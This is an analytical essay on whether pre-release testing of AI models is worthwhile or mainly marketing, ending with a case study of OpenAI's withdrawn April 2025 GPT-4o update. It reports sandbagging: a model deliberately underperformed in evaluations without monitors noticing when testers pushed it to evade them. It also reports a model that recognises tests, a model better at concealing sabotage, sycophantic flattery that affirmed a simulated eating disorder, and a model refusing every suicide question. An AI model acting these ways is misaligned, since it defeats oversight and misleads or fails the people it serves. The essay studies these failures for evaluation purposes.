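# Is testing AI systems before release worthwhile, or mainly marketing?

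## What is tested before release, and what the dispute is about

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all do this and publish at least some of the results. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon, and for bad conduct, such as misleading users or going beyond instructions. Supporters think testing catches faults before they hurt anyone, while critics think it mostly serves to advertise the product, reassure investors and influence lawmakers.

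### From training to release

Testing starts before training ends. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, staff test several snapshots (saved copies of the unfinished model) during training, then judge the version meant for release together with the trend across the snapshots. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that developers add to prevent harmful use. Testers can't easily tell whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

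Capability tests measure what harmful things a model can do. The Indian business newspaper Mint described one in December 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated, and within minutes one copy reported success. By July 2026 the tests had become more specific. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at spotting software flaws but far worse than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, at turning flaws into working attacks. The company let Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but kept blocking it from searching compiled programs, a method attackers use more.

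Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they approximate the test. They ask the model questions that biologists helped write, and they run uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help so that assessors can judge how much it adds. Anthropic did both with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that itself tests models.

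Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and counted how often the model did something OpenAI would not want. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it.

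Such a result is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Torchbearer Community, a group that campaigns on AI risk, warns about this evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a test may look more cautious in it than it would be in use. OpenAI found something close to this when its testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. It did so under instruction, which is very different from doing so unprompted, but a low score is now weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

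Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. Attackers use misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Google DeepMind has specialist teams that red-team by hand, alongside automated checks. OpenAI red-teamed Astra using its own staff, outsiders and programs that generate attacks.

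Tests of safeguards overlap with this but are more routine. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks (tricks that get past a refusal) found in earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. Anthropic tests a finished model on harmful requests and, separately, on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. In a November 2026 research post, reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company made the same point about its own field, saying that a model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a count of refusals but fails the person asking.

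Company staff do most of this work. Anthropic says it ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house, with contributions from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tried the model on simulated computer networks. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods and has subject experts test its models on real tasks from their fields.

After the tests in the round that Mint followed, Anthropic's red team was to advise the company's leaders and board on whether the model had come close to a level that required stronger protections. Some of those protections were not ready, so finding that it had would have delayed the release. Logan Graham, who led the team, said he had never felt a conflict between financial pressure and the company's safety promises. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside tester Apollo Research, was less sure of the industry as a whole. He said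 that without hard constraints, companies can easily talk themselves into cutting the testing short.

A developer may release a model despite faults found in testing. Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage and too prone to act on its own when operating a computer. Anthropic judged that neither finding affected the decision to deploy.

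The results go into a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. The card for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, some of which support calling it a safety report and others a sales brochure. Over forty pages cover general performance in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work, where the company claims several records. The chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattack take up slightly fewer pages combined. A card can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) lists corrections to the Astra card, including health scores that were revised after staff found they had set up the original test wrongly.

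### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A test result can guide a decision only if there is a rule for acting on it. Developers write these rules in safety frameworks, policies that state which results require which safeguards, or a halt. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires more protection. OpenAI has two. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release; a model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic separates models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make new ones (CB-2). METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set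 capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development. Anthropic, for one, has since replaced the version METR surveyed. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic admits that it can't say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as if it does, and adds that the exact answer matters less once the protections are in place.

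### The case for testing

Suppose a new model has a fault that one user in a hundred thousand will run into. If ten million people get the model in the same week, that fault causes a hundred incidents. Very few products reach so many people so fast in identical form. A developer who finds a fault before release can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or wait. After release, people are being hurt while the developer makes the same repair. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has copied those can keep running the model whatever its developer learns later, so the fault may never be repaired in those copies. By this argument, testing is worthwhile if it catches some faults that would do much more harm if found later, even if it misses others.

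People with quite different positions accept some form of testing before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that governments should require safety testing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls safety evaluations the best available tool for understanding the risks. The UK AI Security Institute makes the narrower claim that independent tests give a snapshot of a system's abilities and weak points, and says the science is too new for anyone to use them to certify a model as safe.

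One reason for that caution is that a short review can miss behaviour that emerges later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a model for which Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use. The most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main form of control, and that the emphasis has to shift towards gradual release and monitoring the model in use.

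Some people who take the dangers very seriously have deeper doubts about the tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Mint that he didn't think a safe and effective method of testing such systems existed. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 to build an independent testing organisation and now leads METR, warned in TIME that the plan to test models for danger might rely on tests nobody had yet invented. Both remarks are old by the standards of this field, and the tests have improved. But Anthropic itself conceded in a November 2026 post that a claim of safety is only as sound as the test behind it.

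### Two versions of the marketing charge

The claim that testing is marketing can mean two things, which can't both be true of the same danger. The inflation charge is that companies invent or exaggerate the danger to make their product look powerful. The stalling charge is that the danger is real and companies put on a show of caution to delay real restraint.

Commentators such as Richard Seymour make the inflation charge in its simplest form. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really announcing that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case to business readers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. The critics most often named in connection with this charge hold more specific views.

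Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-author Alex Hanna object to the whole vocabulary. Bender told GeekWire that the term "artificial intelligence" "sells the tech as more than it is". Scroll.in reports that their book *The AI Con* flatly rejects the idea that AI will take over the world. In the podcast notes to *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) mock a US senator's panel on existential risk as a "descent into doomerism". These objections are not about testing itself, but they have a consequence for it. If AI systems are nowhere near being able to take over the world, publishing a test for that ability mainly spreads the idea that they might be.

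Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and makes a narrower criticism. Anthropic built a classifier, or filter, to stop Claude from helping anyone make a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf regards the promise behind it as a magic trick and security theatre, according to AI Now Institute. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect. This argument is about one safeguard, and it could hold for nuclear weapons but not for hacking. In remarks carried by AI Now Institute, she has also said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, but her complaint there is that the company focuses on future catastrophes and neglects harm from present-day chatbots, not that the danger is imaginary.

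In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks claimed that Anthropic's warnings had set off a wave of state regulation that hurt start-ups. He repeated the accusation in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. That reply addresses whether regulation is harmful, but not whether Anthropic wants it for selfish reasons.

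Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI companies' warnings are a marketing ploy in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He also points out that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies; Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013. This is good evidence that they didn't invent the fear to sell their products. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that a company profits from a fear it sincerely holds, and it has no bearing on whether the tests work.

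The charge of stalling comes from the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought AI was advancing faster than companies could control it, and he fears engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and for independent tests before release. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that all this talk was "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. His remark was about the companies' talk, not specifically about testing. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Torchbearer Community, criticizes testing itself. He argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation yet forces a company to halt a model because of a test result.

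The two charges imply opposite responses to a system card that reports an alarming ability. A reader who accepts the inflation charge should discount the result and perhaps resist new rules. One who accepts the stalling charge should believe the result, suspect that the truth is worse, and ask why the company released the model.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology fits neither pattern well. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that advanced models are unsafe because they are too complex for anyone to vouch for and because they do their harm in the setting where people use them. He concludes that testing the model does nothing for real safety. Safety washing means passing off publicity or ordinary product work as progress in safety. He compares the AI industry to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose contaminated peanuts killed nine people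 after its chief executive had staff retest them until the result came back negative.

### Usefulness and motive

Most of these arguments conflate whether testing is useful with why companies do it, but answering one question doesn't settle the other. A company may test out of real concern and catch a serious fault, as supporters believe happens, or test out of the same concern and learn very little, as Russell and Barnes feared. Another company may care only about revenue, and a reputation for safety can be worth a lot to a company about to sell shares. It may still find and fix a dangerous flaw, since business customers won't keep paying for an assistant that strangers can hijack, or it may test for show and learn nothing, as with the peanuts.

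## What would show that testing is worthwhile, and what would show the motive

### What a test is worth

For a test to prevent harm, the model must have a fault, the testers must find it, the developer must change the release because of it, and the change must avert harm that would otherwise have happened. If any of these fails, the test prevents nothing. The expected value of testing is therefore a product, minus what the testing costs:

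value = P(fault) × P(found) × P(acted on) × harm avoided − cost of testing and delay

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. P(found) is the chance that testers find the fault if there is one, and P(acted on) is the chance that the developer acts effectively on a fault that testers have found. Harm avoided is how much the repair reduces the harm. If the developer would have noticed the fault a week after release anyway, this is less than the total damage the fault could do.

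In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 0.1 chance of a serious fault, testers have a 0.5 chance of finding it, the developer has a 0.5 chance of acting on what they find, and acting avoids $1 billion of harm. Multiplying these gives an expected benefit of $25 million. If testing and delay cost $15 million, testing produces a net gain of $10 million. If the developer instead has only a 0.1 chance of acting, the same tests at the same cost have an expected benefit of $5 million, for a net loss of $10 million. Testing breaks even when the chance of acting is 0.3.

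Testing would not be worthwhile for the second company even if its testers found every fault, because the benefit would be $10 million, still less than the cost. Russell and Barnes doubted that anyone could build adequate tests, which is a doubt about P(found). Alfour's complaint that nothing forces a company to halt a model is about P(acted on), which matters at least as much as P(found) with these numbers.

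The estimated benefit is much less stable for catastrophes. If the harm is $1 trillion and the other two probabilities stay at 0.5, testing has an expected benefit of $250 million when the chance of the fault is one in a thousand, but $2.5 million when it is one in a hundred thousand. Nobody can measure which chance is closer to the truth, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about whether testing is worthwhile.

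The formula also makes some harms and benefits of testing easy to overlook. A false alarm delays a harmless model, and a passed test may make users and managers less careful. But engineers who know a test is coming may avoid introducing a fault, a benefit that never appears as a finding.

Researchers can estimate P(found) by comparing the problems testers reported with those users ran into after release, or by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the testers catch. For P(acted on), they can compare the release plan before and after a finding. Harm avoided is the hardest to estimate because it requires a comparable model that was released without the repair, and usually there isn't one.

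Most of the benefit of testing may go to people outside the company. Suppose the company in the first example would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own expected gain from testing would then be $2.5 million, against $15 million of costs. A company that considered only its own gains and costs would skip tests that are worth running for everyone else. If it runs them anyway, it either cares about harm to other people or expects testing to benefit it in some other way, such as by improving its reputation.

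### Evidence about motive

Outsiders can see what a company does but not its motives, and people inside the company may disagree about them. An action is evidence for one motive only if a company with that motive is more likely to take it than a company with the alternative motive. Suppose two companies differ only in why they test. One mainly wants to prevent harm, and the other mainly wants the benefits of a reputation for safety, such as customers, investors and friendly lawmakers.

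Suppose the concerned company would publish an alarming test result with probability 0.6 and the reputation-seeking company with probability 0.5 (these numbers are invented too). The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Someone who starts at even odds between the two motives should multiply those odds by 1.2, which raises the probability of concern only from 50 to about 55 per cent, however frightening the result was.

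Suppose instead that a company quietly shelves a finished model, and that the concerned company would do this with probability 0.3 and the reputation-seeker with probability 0.05. Because the concerned company is six times as likely to do it, the same person now moves from 50 to about 86 per cent, and a sceptic who started at 10 per cent moves to 40. Neither company is likely to shelve a model, so not shelving one is weak evidence, and would move the first person only from 50 to about 42 per cent.

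That ratio of 6 assumes the company withholds the model quietly. A company that mainly wants a good reputation has some reason to withhold a model if it also announces that the model is too dangerous to sell. The probability that it would do so might then be 0.2 instead of 0.05, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is an obvious case to apply this to.

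People will also disagree about the 0.6 and the 0.5. Seymour, who thinks warnings of doom are a sales pitch, would presumably say that a reputation-seeker is eager to publish alarming results, which could push the ratio below 1. But after Anthropic reported disturbing behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. If alarming results frighten customers away, fewer reputation-seekers will publish them, which would push the ratio up.

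Whether publishing an alarming test result works as marketing probably depends on the result. A finding that a model can break into computers advertises its skill, unlike a finding that it gives bad medical advice. If ten alarming system cards were independent evidence, and each multiplied the odds that testing is more than marketing by 1.2, together they would multiply those odds by about 6. But a single decision to publish such findings may lie behind all ten, so they are weaker evidence than one shelved model.

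### Costly signals

*Signaling*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, similarly defines a signal as an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true". The part about cost comes from economics, particularly Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

Spence considered an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by things the applicant can change, such as education. In his example some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Reaching education level y takes a combined y in money and effort for the less productive workers, but only y/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

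A less productive worker will not study if 1 > 2 − y*, which means that the required level, y*, is above 1. A more productive worker will study if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means that y* is below 2. So the employer can tell them apart by setting any required level between 1 and 2. At 1.5, the less productive worker would get 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while the more productive worker would get 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so each does what the employer expected.

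Education signals productivity only because it is easier for more productive workers. If it were equally hard for everyone, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. So an action's expense alone doesn't reveal a company's motive. A six-month delay would lose a concerned company and a reputation-seeking one the same sales. The delay can still distinguish them because the concerned company values the lower risk of hurting people, and so loses less on balance.

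Education in Spence's example is a perfect signal of productivity but doesn't make anyone more productive, so it is otherwise a waste. In principle, tests that catch nothing could likewise be good evidence that a company cares.

The comparison with job applicants has limits. In Spence's model, employers eventually see how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken beliefs. Nobody can observe a company's motive that directly, so a mistaken belief about it can last. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers release models repeatedly, and a company that misleads people about one model may be trusted less when it releases the next.

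Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a policy brief from CSET. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They describe four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate AI models.
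- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a company or government makes a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall later. The brief's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back. An investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, is one example.

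Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also counted this as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that tensions between the board and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached a crisis after its publication. If she is right, OpenAI's leadership cared a good deal about how outsiders compared its signals with a rival's.

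Some of these are much better evidence than others when applied to testing. A company gives up nothing when it promises to test, so the promise's value as evidence depends on whether breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development, and PC Gamer quoted the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sincere company might reason that way too, but a promise that a company can drop when competition gets fierce is not very strong evidence of how it will behave then.

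Reducible costs have a different problem. A company that learns to understand its models better can probably also repair them faster and sell them more easily, so a company seeking a good reputation has reason to make the same investment.

Publicity can offset almost any of these costs. Spence noted that education may bring returns other than wages, such as status, and that these must be counted too. If a delayed release gains a company more from favourable coverage than it loses in sales, a company seeking reputation will also delay. There is a little evidence that taking a public stand can benefit a company. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. The report is second-hand and the refusal was not a safety test, so this is weak evidence.

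*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, examines how hard a signal is to fake and how its meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. System cards look vulnerable on both counts. A company can publish a long one after shallow testing. And if buyers come to expect system cards, companies that care nothing about safety will publish them too, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 and makes a card weaker evidence that a company cares about safety.

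A delay may also have another cause, such as a bug, a shortage of computing power or a legal problem. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on one capability index. That wait was weak evidence that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release, because Americans were already using it.

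Even when safety really is the reason, a company may have had little choice. Toner called OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August 2026 a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Whether a company chose to pause doesn't affect how useful the pause is, but it matters a great deal for judging motive, since a company that has to pause will do so regardless of what it wants.

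### Crash tests that insurers pay for

Crash tests funded by American car insurers are a good example of useful tests with a commercial motive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. IIHS's *Member groups* states that insurers and their associations still fund it entirely.

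Insurers have an interest in this because they pay when people crash. Some of the institute's choices fit that interest closely. IIHS (2025) explains that it began rating head restraints because neck sprains and strains are the injuries people report most often in car insurance claims. It also began rating systems that prevent reversing crashes, which seldom injure anyone seriously but are among the most common claims.

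The institute rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and it has compared the ratings with what happened to drivers on real roads. In its moderate overlap test, 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. In the small overlap test, only 25 per cent does, so the impact misses most of the structure that absorbs the crash. In the original side test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 miles per hour. The table shows how much lower a driver's risk is than in a car rated poor. For two of the tests, the institute reports only the figure for cars rated good.

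| Test | Risk to the driver | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front (original) | Death in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle | 46% | – | – |
| Side (original) | Death in a left-side crash | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Driver-side small overlap front | Death in any frontal crash | 12% | 11% | 5% |
| Roof strength | Death or serious injury in a rollover | 34% | – | – |

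The institute was evaluating its own test, so the methods matter. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) used federal records of crashes from 2000 to 2009 and controlled for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It included only cars with side airbags, so the 70 per cent is not simply the effect of having airbags. More careful drivers may still choose cars with better ratings, and the controls would not fully account for that.

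The small overlap figures look weak beside the others, partly because of the data. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) had to count all frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, because small overlap crashes couldn't be identified in the federal databases. The effect in small overlap crashes alone is probably larger. The 5 per cent figure for a marginal rating is not statistically significant, according to the study's abstract, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. IIHS also acknowledges that it has not yet documented any real-world benefit from a good rating over a poor one for systems that brake to avoid other vehicles.

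The carmakers had commercial motives as well. IIHS says they design cars with the tests in mind because they know buyers consult the ratings. When the small overlap test began in 2012, about 10 per cent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one. By 2023, virtually all the vehicles tested earned a good rating. In the formula, P(acted on) was high because a bad rating could reduce a carmaker's sales.

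But the carmakers sometimes improved only what the institute tested. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger side. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor rating, because its structure was pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. Some of the SUVs looked the same on both sides but still performed differently. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017.

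Something similar happened with the back seat, which the original front test did not assess. According to IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test*, research had shown that belted passengers in newer vehicles now run a higher risk of fatal injury in the rear than in the front. None of the five small cars in that round earned a good rating when the test included a dummy behind the driver. An AI developer can make the same mistake by training away only the fault a test detects and leaving a closely related one.

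The comparison has limits. For crash tests at its own facility, IIHS buys cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't hand over a specially prepared one. Carmakers run some of the tests themselves, but they have to submit the results to the institute for review. The institute's funders lose money if a rating fails to predict injuries, whereas an AI developer that sets itself an easy test may lose nothing for years. An experiment with pollution auditors in India found that who pays a tester can change what the tester reports. The institute could also check its ratings because thousands of people die in car crashes every year. The worst harms that AI developers test for have mostly not happened, so nobody can make a table like the one above for them.

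### What each motive predicts

Real companies will have mixed motives, and the law or a fear of lawsuits may make them test whatever they want. Still, the two motives lead to different expectations. If a company tests mainly to prevent harm, one would expect that:

- bad results delay, restrict or cancel releases, including some results that the company could have kept secret;
- the company publishes faults that make the product look worse, as well as abilities that make it look powerful;
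- outside testers get enough time and access to find something, and can publish it without the company's approval;
- the company keeps to its testing rules when a rival is about to overtake it.

If it tests mainly for the sake of its reputation, one would expect that:

- the alarming results mostly concern abilities that customers might pay for, and appear alongside a launch;
- releases go ahead on schedule whatever the testers find, or a model "too dangerous" to release becomes safe enough once a competitor has something similar;
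- the company relaxes a threshold as its own models get close to it;
- testing shrinks when nobody outside is paying attention;
- the company welcomes regulation in general and opposes particular rules that would let someone else stop a release.

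## GPT-4o, April 2025: an update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the longer one, OpenAI described the checks it ran before release and admitted that some of its testers had been uneasy.

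### What the update changed

OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates work. Staff train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

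The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings have more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, so a developer could raise that weight in several modest steps and see no problem until the last one.

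OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and people often like agreement at the time but regret it later.

OpenAI said that, besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions. In one case from Bloomberg, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

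OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored it over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At least some users had the flattering model for about five days.

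### What each check showed

OpenAI described four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behaviour |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
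| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tests for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, but only in models that may be at the frontier. It red-teams only those models and ones with new features that bring new risks. Neither procedure would be an obvious way to discover that a chatbot had become too agreeable.

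The user trial was an especially poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably helped cause it. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model should do well in such a trial even if its advice hasn't improved. The good result was evidence that people enjoyed using the model, but almost none that it wasn't flattering them.

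No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

The update passed partly because the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users trying to do harm, whereas a flattered user may have asked an innocent question and received a bad answer. OpenAI did test for some faults that don't require a malicious user, including hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

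The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good test scores and trial users were happy with it, but a few of the experts disliked how it felt. OpenAI decided to release it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers lost that argument because they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers, and OpenAI had no formal rule that a problem with the model's personality could stop a release. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

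### What OpenAI promised

Across the two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other automated tests and user trials;
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good;
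- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgement block a launch would have stopped the April release if the company had followed it then. It is also among the hardest of its promises for outsiders to check. They can see whether OpenAI announces its updates, but the company doesn't have to disclose that it overruled an uneasy tester, particularly if nothing goes wrong.

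OpenAI disclosed both the flattery and the testers' warning this time, which is some evidence about its motives. Admitting to the flattery proves little, because users had already posted about it. Disclosing the warning is stronger evidence, because outsiders might never have learned of it and it made the decision to release look worse. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had some reason to leave the warning out, though it might also have feared that an employee would leak it.

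### The week of testing in May 2024

A year earlier, OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of the original GPT-4o, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new protocol for testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before testing began, company leaders had already set a May launch date and OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

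OpenAI disputed part of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. The company promised to allow more time in future.

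He also described preparations that make the week look less careless. The team held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which model people received, but the launch would have stayed on schedule. The advisory group that reviews the risks had also been told to expect little time to consider the results.

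According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, families suing OpenAI go further, alleging in complaints filed in November 2025 that the company compressed months of planned testing into that week because Altman wanted to launch a day before Google unveiled its own model. OpenAI's representative confirmed that testing was squeezed into that week, but the alleged motive is unconfirmed.

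The hurried testing in 2024 doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the flattery in 2025. Those tests covered catastrophic abilities, and another month of testing GPT-4o on pathogens would probably have revealed nothing about how it treats a lonely or deluded user. In both cases, though, OpenAI gave its testers limited power to slow a release.

### What is known about harm to users

Most of the serious allegations about GPT-4o concern the model in general, not the April update. The best-known case involves Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out.

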